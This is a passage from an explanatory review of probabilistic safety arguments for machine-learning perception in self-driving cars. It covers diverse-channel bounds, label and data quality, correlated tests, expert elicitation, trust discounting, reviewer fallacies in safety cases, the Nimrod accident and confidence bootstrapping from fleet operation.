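The third step would not work with two ordinary failure probabilities, because A's failure suggests that the demand was hard, and a hard demand makes an imperfect B more likely to fail. But a hard demand can't introduce a fault into B, and the second step already assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

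Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be connected. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the safety requirements. If they did, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.01. If they did not, p_A is 0.01 and p_B is 0.5. The weighted averages are about 0.0011 and 0.059, which multiply to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then average, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times as much.

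Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes the whole system fail. The bound becomes approximately

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities that A will fail and that B is imperfect. They argue that C could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, but suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, in line with the recommended limit for common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. With that value, the bound in the first example doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect from 1% to 0.01% would only bring it down to about 10⁻⁵, because C remains. C is also a judgement, and no feasible test could confirm a value that low.

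The claim that B is perfect is fragile too, because a single dangerous fault found in testing disproves it. Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must then replace the whole channel. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", which allows B to have faults if they cause failures extremely rarely. If the rate of those failures is at most ε, B adds at most ε to the bound.

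None of BMW's three sensor channels could serve as B, because all of them use neural networks with known errors. A simple emergency-stop function might qualify, but it needs data about obstacles. If that data comes from the same perception software the rest of the car uses, a missed obstacle makes both channels fail, and the probability of that belongs in C. In aviation, for example, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of sensor data. The aircraft had no separately designed backup for that algorithm.

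## Can data quality and conditions of use be given reliable numbers?

The stop-sign calculation puts the share of wrong labels at 0.001 and the share of uses outside the operating scope at 0.0005. Nobody can get either figure by running the recogniser. Without credit for monitors, the two together take up three quarters of the permitted 0.002, before counting any signs the recogniser misses. The calculation also assumes that the test images represent German streets, and it has no term for the chance that they don't.

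Kläs and colleagues chose both figures as illustrations, so a real project would have to find its own. They also considered improving the data until its flaws no longer matter, but their experience with data science projects suggests this would usually go far beyond what is reasonably practicable. Developers therefore need to know how many flaws will remain.

### Rechecking the labels

The zero-failure rule applies to labels as well as images. To show at 99.99% confidence that at most one label in 1,000 is wrong, developers must recheck ln(10,000)/0.001, or about 9,200, randomly chosen labels without finding an error. At one minute per label, this takes about 150 hours.

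The developers will probably find an error, though, unless the labels are much better than required. If one label in 2,000 is wrong, a sample of 9,200 labels has only a 1% chance of containing no errors. At that error rate, they would need to recheck about 48,000 labels and allow up to 24 errors to have a roughly even chance of success.

The developers also have to sample outside the test set, because that is where the mislabelled stop signs are. If these are scattered among 10 million other images, a fault rate of 0.001 means about 100 mislabelled stop signs, or one per 100,000 images. Showing that there are no more than that takes about 920,000 rechecks. The figure of 9,200 applies only if the developers can sample real stop signs directly, for example from a road authority's register of sign locations, and then look up how people labelled each one.

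Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they overlook half of the wrong labels, 9,200 rechecks that find no error support only a fault rate of up to 0.002, which is the whole target. Kläs and colleagues suggest measuring how often several people disagree about the same image, but this doesn't reveal images that everyone misreads. Suppose two people each mislabel 1% of images. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 2% of images and are both wrong on 0.01%. If instead all the mistakes fall on the 5% of images that are hardest to read, and each person gets a fifth of those wrong, they disagree on 1.6% of all images, slightly less than before, but are both wrong on 0.2%, which is 20 times as many.

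Jöckel and colleagues use an algorithm called confident learning to find suspicious labels. It flags labels that differ from a trained model's high-confidence predictions. It can't count the errors that remain, because it doesn't flag wrong labels that match the model's predictions. These labels are the most likely to hide a miss, since the recogniser may well make the same mistake. Jöckel and colleagues distinguish data analysis, which looks for weak points to fix, from data testing, which estimates how many are left. The estimate needs a new random sample drawn after the corrections.

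### Do the images represent the road?

Even with perfect labels, a test set can lack some kinds of images that occur in real use. The developers can assume the worst and count all encounters of those kinds as misses, as they do for use outside the scope. To show at 99.99% confidence that such encounters make up at most 0.0005 of real encounters, they would need to check about 18,400 fresh, randomly chosen ones and find none of a kind missing from the test set.

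But someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Developers can easily check whether the test set includes night, snow and dirty lenses, but they won't check for a difference nobody has thought of. The fresh encounters must also be a fair sample of future driving, which is what the developers were trying to show about the test set. If they could be sure of drawing such a sample, they could use it as the test set.

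Data that contain conditions in the wrong proportions are easier to correct than data that lack some conditions entirely. To correct the proportions, developers can weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as Herd and colleagues do in CUBICS.

Counting images can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. When images of the same sign fail together, developers should count signs instead. Suppose the 100,000 images show only 5,000 different signs, each photographed 20 times as a car approached, and the recogniser misses seven of the signs in every photograph. That makes 140 misses, which is within the limit of 148, so the recogniser passes. If the developers count signs, they have seven misses in 5,000, and the upper bound at the same confidence is about 0.0046, more than twice the target.

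### When more successes reduce confidence

An assessor often can't tell how strongly test results depend on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for this uncertainty with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. They apply the method to a nuclear protection system and find that assuming the results are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

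The model's two unknowns are x, the probability that the system fails on a demand, and λ, the probability that it fails again on the next demand after a failure. If λ equals x, the outcomes of the demands are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. If λ = 1, the system fails on either every demand in the test or none, so its chance of passing is 1 − x however long the test is.

This extreme case is fairly plausible. It arises if the marking program can't recognise the system's failures, or if the procedure that generates the tests never produces the demands that cause them.

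In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor evaluating the claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The assessor is 75% sure that it fails at most once in 100,000. The table shows their worst case for an assessor who is certain the tests are independent and for one who sees a 1% chance that the results are positively correlated.

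| Demands without a failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.99% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.3% |

When doubt about the test is included, confidence peaks at about 97.5% and then falls sharply, even though the test records no failures. In the worst case, a system that meets the engineering goal has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 demands, so it would almost certainly have failed by the millionth. The remaining explanation for the failure-free record is that the system is slightly too unreliable and the test cannot detect this.

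Most people would conclude from a million successes that the system is better than the goal, but the method doesn't allow that conclusion because the assessor has stated no belief about better systems. If the system is simple enough that it may have no faults, the assessor can also state how likely that is, and confidence then no longer falls. For a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure is free of faults, with the same 1% doubt, confidence levels off at 98.6% however many more tests are run.

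A few failures can help in the long run, because they show that the test can reveal failures and that the results are not perfectly correlated. The assessor then needs many more successes to offset them, but confidence can eventually approach certainty if the initial doubt about independence was small enough. Checking the test itself is usually more practical, for example by planting known faults and seeing whether the marking program catches them.

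### Asking experts about the future

Fleet records can show how often cars have crossed into France, but not whether Germany will redesign its stop sign. For questions like this, Kläs and colleagues rely partly on experts and refer developers to the literature on structured elicitation, which turns expert judgement into probabilities by a fixed procedure. Methods differ, but a typical one works as follows:

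1. The organisers define the quantity precisely enough that someone could later check it, such as the share of next year's stop-sign encounters that involve a new design.
2. The experts study the same evidence. Each then privately gives a best estimate and a range, with reasons.
3. They compare their reasons and may revise their answers.
4. The organisers combine the answers. Some methods give more weight to experts who did well on practice questions with known answers.

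In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe another technique, in which experts see imaginary records of successes and failures and say how much each would surprise them. They point to NUREG-1150, a major American study of nuclear risk, which used formal elicitation where experiments and analysis could not supply the numbers. Formal elicitation is meant to make judgements more transparent, more repeatable and less biased. It does not reveal a pre-existing correct probability. If several values remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend checking whether the conclusion changes between them.

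People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. Around 40% of the ranges missed it, and about 20% still did after feedback. Experts may do better in their own field, but those who assess critical systems rarely find out whether they were right.

It is also hard to check whether an expert's high confidence is justified. Under the zero-failure rule, an expert must make 59 "95% sure" judgements without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that such judgements are wrong at most 5% of the time. For judgements at the 99.99% level of the stop-sign example, the number rises to about 30,000.

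Some uncertainties also can't be expressed as a single share. Suppose the experts see a 1% chance that Germany will introduce a new stop sign next year and replace a tenth of the old ones. The average share of new signs is then 0.001, but the actual share will be either zero or 0.1, which is 50 times the permitted miss probability. Nobody can rule out a 1% possibility at 99.99% confidence, so the developers would have to use 0.1 in the formula, and no test result could then meet the target. They would do better to limit the claim, for example by stating that it expires when a new design appears on the road.

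### Discounting the test result

Instead of estimating each flaw separately, an assessor could ask how far to trust the test as a whole. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, do this with subjective logic, the method from the traffic-cone example, which divides the support for a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r passes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

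The uncertainty shrinks as the test grows. To get a single expected pass rate, the assessor adds half the uncertainty to the belief. If the assessor doubts the data, trust discounting multiplies both the belief and the disbelief by a trust value t and moves the rest into uncertainty.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, combine such opinions to judge whether a component meets a safety requirement and how confident an assessor can be in that judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a component passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, a pass rate of 99.5% against a target of 98%. The assessor has doubts about the labels and how well the data represent real use, and so sets the trust at 0.985. The expected rate then falls to 98.76%, which still meets the target, but the lower confidence bound no longer does.

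The discount leaves an uncertainty of 0.015. This doubt of 1.5% widens the 95% range about as much as discarding all but about 131 of the 40,000 test results would. The lower end of the range falls from 99.4% to about 96.3%. More testing would hardly raise the lower end, because the uncertainty from the discount would remain.

Kläs and colleagues would add a worst-case error term instead. If up to 1.5% of the test cases could hide failures, the pass rate might be as low as 99.5% − 1.5% = 98.0%, exactly on target. Allowing for sampling error lowers it to about 97.9%, just below the target. The discounted average of 98.76% is more lenient than this worst case because it counts half of the uncertainty as passes, while the discounted lower bound of 96.3% is stricter.

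A third reading is that the whole data set has a 1.5% chance of being worthless. If the data are sound, the test result is well above the target, so on this reading the assessor should be about 98.5% sure that the component meets it. The discounted distribution gives only about 82%, so the conclusion can depend heavily on what the 1.5% means.

The worst-case term is easier to defend because it refers to something people can count. An auditor who doubts that at most one label in 1,000 is wrong can recheck some labels. There is no similar check for a trust value of 0.985. Discounting, however, can include doubts that nobody knows how to count, and it makes them visible in the result.

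In Herd and Burton's example, the lower estimate of a network's accuracy depends heavily on which doubts are counted. The network recognises 470 of 480 roadworks signs, or 98%. When only the small sample is taken into account, the 95% range starts at 95.6%. Herd and Burton then discount for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy, and the lower end falls to 94%. If the data also cover only 99% of the listed combinations of conditions, it falls to about 91%, and with 90% coverage it falls to about 70%.

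The calibration discount is questionable because poor calibration does not change which signs a network misses, and the test has already counted those misses. Coverage does not measure trust either, because the discount treats a missing combination of conditions the same whether it is common on the road or almost never occurs. Herd and Burton say that further empirical work is needed to find out how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

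### Records that omit the type of failure

Records from real driving also have quality problems. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily, and a record may show that it failed but not which of the two failures occurred.

Salako and Muhammad test whether recording the type of each failure matters to an assessor who wants to limit the total probability of failure. Their assessor is 90% sure beforehand that this total is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision and needs 95% confidence in a weaker limit. In their first scenario, where the monitor makes no mistakes, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the records would have shown the type of a failure.

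In the second scenario, the monitor reaches the required confidence and then fails on the next decision. The table shows how many more correct decisions it needs to regain that confidence if it had made about 9 × 10¹¹ before the failure.

| What the assessor can rule out beforehand | Type of failure not recorded | Type of failure recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A total failure probability below a tiny minimum | About 10¹⁰ | No finite number is enough |
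| A probability below 10⁻¹⁵ for either type | About 10¹⁰ | About 10¹³ |

The assessor who knows less therefore asks for less evidence. To see why, suppose the failure was a false alarm. In the top row, the assessor has ruled out a perfect monitor, but not one whose only failures are missed dangers. Under the worst prior, therefore, a good enough monitor never gives false alarms. A single false alarm then proves that the monitor isn't good enough, and no later run of successes can change that conclusion. If the record shows only "one failure", this contradiction doesn't arise, because even a good monitor was expected to fail in some way.

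In the bottom row, the assessor rules out this possibility by setting a minimum for each type of failure. A good monitor can now give a false alarm, but in the worst case the probability is only 10⁻¹⁵. Recovery is therefore possible, but it takes about 1,000 times as many decisions as in the calculation without failure types.

Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees a cautious answer only for the evidence and model the assessor gives it. If a detail is missing, the answer may be too optimistic. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the record and using the lowest resulting confidence. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

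The infinite requirement doesn't show that the monitor is dangerous. Few people would believe that a good monitor can never give a false alarm, and the assessor can avoid the requirement by justifying a minimum probability, however small, for each type of failure. Tests of pedestrian detectors, for example, have repeatedly found that even the best ones make some errors. Oddly, the assessor needs evidence that the monitor is imperfect in both ways to regain confidence in it after a failure. The figures are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not link them to accident rates. But the practical lesson is to record the type of each failure, which takes far less work than testing trillions of extra decisions.

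Even a detailed record can misclassify an event. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. To tell which, someone has to simulate what the car would have done without the monitor, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad's calculation leaves out this uncertainty, which amounts to assuming that every label is correct.

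### Measurement, worst cases and judgement

Developers can measure part of each input and limit another part by assuming the worst, but some of it remains a matter of judgement.

| Input | What developers can measure | Worst case they can assume | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Errors in a random sample of real signs | Every wrong label hides a miss | Mistakes that all reviewers share |
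| Use outside the scope | Past trips abroad | Every such use is a miss | Future changes to signs and streets |
| Representative data | How often listed conditions occur | Every encounter of a missing kind is a miss | Conditions that nobody has listed |
| Connected tests | Repeated images of the same sign | All images of a sign fail together | Whether the test can reveal the failures that matter |
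| Failure records | The type of each failure, if someone logs it | The least favourable combination of types | Whether an intervention was necessary |

The worst-case assumptions cover the effect of a flaw, but not how common it is. For example, counting every out-of-scope use as a miss is safe only if the developers also have a reliable upper limit on the number of such uses.

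## Does the combined argument make an assurance case more or less trustworthy?

Putting uncertain figures into a calculation could make an assurance case more trustworthy or just more complicated. Kläs and colleagues write only that their structure "might" increase integrity, and they support this with reasoning rather than a trial. A case has high integrity if it fails when the system is unsafe. For a calculation as simple as the stop-sign one, we can work out how often an unsafe system would cause the case to fail.

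### Deductions and credits

Suppose, with invented figures, that a recogniser misses 0.24% of stop signs, which is above the target of 0.2%. Wrong labels hide some of these misses, so testers see misses on only 0.14% of signs. In a test of 100,000 images, they would count about 140. The tests-only rule allows 148, so this unsafe recogniser would pass about three times in four. If the developers set aside 0.1 percentage points of the target for wrong labels, the rule allows only 63 misses, and the recogniser would almost never pass. A much better recogniser, with 0.05% visible misses and 0.05% hidden ones, would still pass 97% of the time.

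Crediting a monitor can have the opposite effect. Assume now that all labels are correct and the car never leaves its scope. The developers credit the monitor with catching 30% of misses, but on the road it catches none. The rule then allows about 223 misses in the test. A recogniser that misses 0.22% of signs would pass about six times in ten, although it would almost never pass if judged on tests alone.

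Including wrong labels and out-of-scope use makes the result more cautious than leaving them out, even if the developers underestimate them. A bad estimate of the credit for detection, however, can be worse than giving no credit. This partly answers the complaint that a combined argument makes more assumptions, because only the credits are new assumptions. They need stronger evidence than the estimates of wrong labels and out-of-scope use.

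But in practice, deductions and credits tend to appear together, because a team that has just lost a quarter of its target to out-of-scope use has a strong motive to look for a monitor whose credit would make up the loss.

### Which assumptions matter

Once an assumption has a number, people can calculate how much the result depends on it. The bound for the recogniser with 148 misses was 0.00235 with all terms included. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others unchanged, to bring the bound down to the target of 0.002.

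| Input | Value used | Value that would just meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Share of misses that the monitor catches | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Share of uses outside the scope | 0.0005 | None, even at zero |
| Share of out-of-scope uses detected | 0.495 | None, even at 1 |

Disagreement between the developers and their auditor about how often cars cross into France would not affect the verdict. They would do better to recheck labels or collect more misses to test the monitor on. If the assurance case had described the four factors only in words, they might have seemed equally important.

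### Adjusting the inputs until the system passes

A team that wants to pass could also use the same table. An auditor would probably question halving the share of wrong labels, but the team could instead make each of the four inputs 18% more favourable. The bound would then fall to 0.00199, and the recogniser would pass with the same 148 misses. The share of wrong labels would go from 0.001 to 0.00082 and the monitor's catch rate from 0.30 to 0.354, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

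This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A team whose system has just failed will recheck its inputs for excessive caution and probably find some, but it would have had no reason to look for excessive optimism if the system had passed.

The bound of 0.00235 also looks more exact than it is. If the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from half to twice the assumed value, the bound could be anywhere from 0.0020 to 0.0031.

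The argument's size is another problem. The stop-sign calculation has five inputs for one component, and each needs its own evidence. A whole car has many components, and the engineers also have to justify how they combined them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a standard definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

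A calculation that nobody has time to follow may be valid, but it fails the second of those requirements. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) looked for ways to automate the checking of safety arguments. Reviewers still had to do this work by hand, and the expertise was expensive.

### What two reviewers found in three safety cases

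In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available cases and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Length reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list | Found by both |
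|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The flaws were often basic. In the first case, four statements supported the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them established only that someone had specified various parts of the training. The whole-airspace case included an argument that each region was safe, but left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The waste case, which both reviewers found the most convincing, included a claim that uncertainties were treated pessimistically, but no evidence that they were. The stop-sign case, where Kläs and colleagues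 ask for "sufficiently pessimistic" expert estimates, could easily have the same gap.

The two reviewers found mostly different flaws, which is at least as worrying as the flaws themselves. In the aircraft-distance case, 15 of the 29 flaws were repetitions of one bad inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 15 distinct flaws, only one of which both reviewers found.

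The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A found four of reviewer B's eight flaws, or half. If the ten flaws A found were also half of the total, there were about 20, and the two reviewers together missed about six. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both reviewers probably spot the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on the same difficult inputs. They therefore probably missed more than six, although the counts are too small for a precise estimate.

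These results don't show that the systems were unsafe, and two of the three cases were preliminary. They also provide little evidence about combined calculations, because none of the 45 flaws was an error in probability or statistics. The researchers later drew up a list of 33 fallacies that does include such errors, among them unrepresentative samples, false precision and relying on a model without showing that it matches the system. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether the list helps reviewers find flaws.

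*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, lists similar weaknesses that a regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found in poor safety cases. They include assertions in place of arguments, unjustified assumptions, major hazards that nobody identified, and poor handling of data of uncertain origin. The manual doesn't report how common each problem was.

### The Nimrod safety case

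On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to find this kind of danger. The safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

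The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had carried out the first two phases of the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and had deliberately kept those figures from its customer. Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

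Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long service record is evidence that can support some prior confidence. But engineers had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the aircraft flew without it for roughly the first 20 years of that record. There had also been warnings, including a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

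The Nimrod case sorted hazards into categories and did not calculate a combined failure probability, so it can't show whether such a calculation would have helped. That would have depended on how the engineers treated the open hazards. If they had added up only the hazards they had finished assessing, each hazard they left open would have made the total look better. If they had assumed the worst about every open hazard, as Kläs and colleagues do for out-of-scope use, the case would have failed and someone would have had to look at H73.

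Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, so the accident is a reason to do safety cases properly rather than abandon them. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called them invaluable but wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written with the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk rather than assume safety.

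He criticized Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing an assurance case as a diagram of claims and evidence. He had seen diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also thought such a diagram could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe. A calculation that starts from a target of 0.002 has the same weakness.

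### Putting the objections into the case

Support for the available safeguards comes largely from reasoning and accidents rather than from measurements of how well they work. *Safety Cases* asks which research methods and settings could produce evidence that safety-case methods are effective, and how to judge that evidence.

One safeguard is to include the arguments against the system. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) discusses a "dialectic" extension of Goal Structuring Notation, which lets people add a counter-claim to the diagram and link it to whatever it challenges. For the stop-sign recogniser, someone might add that the monitor does worse on misses hidden by wrong labels. The objection then stays visible next to the 30% catch rate until someone answers it.

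They also discuss Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, 2023) describes how the company decides that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo checks whether a car meets the acceptance criteria, whether those criteria are sufficient, and whether its evaluation methods are credible. In the stop-sign case, this would mean questioning the target of 0.002 and the formula as well as the test result.

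Burton and colleagues think that combining extensions to conventional assurance "may go some way" towards closing the gap between AI-based systems and conventional ones.

Writing down objections helps only if people look hard for them. Under Greenwell and colleagues' definition of arguing from ignorance, it is a fallacy to claim that there are no other hazards because nobody knows of any, unless the case describes a sufficiently thorough search that found none. Developers who write their own objections may also choose the ones they can answer.

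### Reviewers who are supposed to find flaws

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends appointing challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developers' reasoning. The overlap between Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers suggests that one or two challengers are not enough. Suppose a case has 20 flaws and each reviewer independently finds half of them. Two reviewers would miss five on average. Five reviewers would have about an even chance of finding all 20, and nine would have a 96% chance. If some flaws are harder to find than others, even nine may not be enough.

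Formal independence is no guarantee either, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalls similar evidence from a former railway inspector, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in *Nimrod Review* that the British government had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. The government also created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. The current manual requires the people responsible for an aircraft to name the risk controls they consider weak and to justify relying on them. It is also sensible to ask whether a runtime monitor is weak and what justifies relying on it. But the government changed so much at once that we can't tell from the reform how much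 any single safeguard contributed.

Kläs and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that certification bodies would also need much greater expertise, and that reviewing an assurance case can easily take more work than going through a checklist. A certifier could no longer claim to be responsible only for compliance with a standard and not for the system's safety. The researchers note that this is true of any complex system certified this way, with or without AI.

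Making certifiers responsible for the conclusion could raise integrity, because they are outside the company. It could also lower integrity if certifiers lack the expertise and approve calculations they can't judge. Kläs and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which experts develop an assurance case for a whole type of product and turn it into a checklist. Certifiers would then have less to review, but would still need to check that the general case fits the particular product.

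### Fixing the inputs and showing the alternatives

A team can't adjust its inputs to fit the result if it has to set them before seeing it. The developers of the recogniser would record their figures for wrong labels and out-of-scope use, with their reasons, before running the final test. The monitor's catch rate comes from the misses in that test, so they can set beforehand only the method for calculating it. The ban on extending a zero-failure test after a failure serves the same purpose.

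This works less well than it sounds, because developers usually know roughly how good their recogniser is before the final test. They have measured it on other data throughout development, so they can guess how generous the inputs need to be. It would be safer for someone outside the team to set the figures that depend on judgement. If new information shows that a figure was wrong, the team should correct it and report the result with both values.

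Developers can also report the claim with and without each disputed term. For the recogniser with 148 misses, the results are:

| Calculation | Bound | Meets 0.002? |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.00235 | No |
| Without wrong labels | 0.00165 | Yes |
| Without out-of-scope use | 0.00210 | No |
| Without credit for the monitor | 0.00325 | No |
| Without credit for the GPS check | 0.00260 | No |

Only the label term changes the verdict when left out by itself, but leaving out terms one at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Leaving out both wrong labels and credit for the monitor gives a bound of 0.00225, so the recogniser fails again. Of the 12 ways to include or leave out these terms, the recogniser passes in four, all of which leave out wrong labels. An auditor who sees that result knows to start with the wrong labels, even without following the rest of the mathematics.

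The comparison covers only the terms in the formula. It would not reveal, for example, that the test images contain no snow, so the developers still need challengers who look for what is missing.

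## Can operation after release confirm the number?

A safety number argued before release is a prediction, and even careful predictions can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Operation is an obvious check on the number because it also tests assumptions that the developers never wrote down. For example, cars tested only on images without snow will still meet snow in their first winter.

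Operation can confirm some targets faster than others. A large fleet passes so many stop signs that it could confirm the recogniser's target within a day, provided someone can establish where the signs were. Deaths are so rare that confirming a target for them takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

### Starting with a few cars

Developers usually limit the early risk by releasing a few vehicles and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how much further operation a record without mishaps can justify. They ask how likely the fleet is to complete a given amount of further operation without a mishap, rather than whether its failure rate is below some limit.

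The calculation starts from P, the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault. Suppose the fleet has completed T trips without a mishap and the assessor wants to know about the next kT trips. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T trips. The probability that the next kT trips go well is then at least the smallest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of

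[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

If x is close to 0, the first T trips would almost certainly have exposed a fault. If x is close to 1, faults cause mishaps so rarely that the next trips will probably be free of them too. The worst case lies in between, and for P = 0.9 and k = 5 it is at x ≈ 0.69, where the probability is 0.94. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system is free of dangerous faults can therefore be at least 94% sure that the fleet will complete five times as many trips as it already has without a mishap.

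The table shows the prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no mishap. Its middle column applies to a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further time, as a multiple of past time, for a growing fleet | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% |
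| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

An operating record can make the assessor much more confident about short periods of future operation. The record adds almost nothing for a period 100 times its own length, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from the prior.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles at a restricted site such as a mine run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5, that record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the operator instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record covers only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the period above 15 months. The operator can use this calculation to choose how fast to expand.

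### What a clean pilot leaves open

A self-driving car that relies on neural networks is unlikely to be free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues use an approximation for its first months. Their assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, roughly the human death rate. The assessor also wants 90% confidence that each next stage will pass without an accident. This gives k = 3, so each stage can include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One test car drives 10,000 km in the first month, three cars drive in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 car-months without an accident, the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months.

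This is a sensible way to contain risk, but it provides little evidence about the rate. A car with ten times that accident rate would have a 99% chance of completing the first three months without an accident, and about a 96% chance of completing the next stage without one. It would easily meet the 90% requirement because the fleet is so small that a crash is unlikely even if the car is rather dangerous.

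The first car shares the road with other people before it has any driving record, when the assessor has only the prior confidence of 80%. A talk described on the blog Safe Autonomy argues that bootstrapping from mishap-free testing exposes the public to undue risk, even when the argument starts from a system that is "probably perfect". It proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on the distance driven. The objection is strongest for the first stage, when the assessor can rely only on the argument made beforehand.

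The method also stops working after the first accident, which reduces confidence to zero. That is reasonable if the accident comes very early, but a car that exactly meets a limit of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre has a 10% chance of an accident within about 10 million km and a 50% chance within 70 million. Ordinary statistics work well once there have been many accidents. Bishop and colleagues leave the period between the first accident and that point to future research.

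### When the software changes

All of this assumes that the car stays the same. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report that IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. A fleet with monthly software updates would have to start collecting evidence again every month. Salako and colleagues find this too strict, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. The old record is still relevant, but how relevant depends on the reasons for believing that the new version is no worse.

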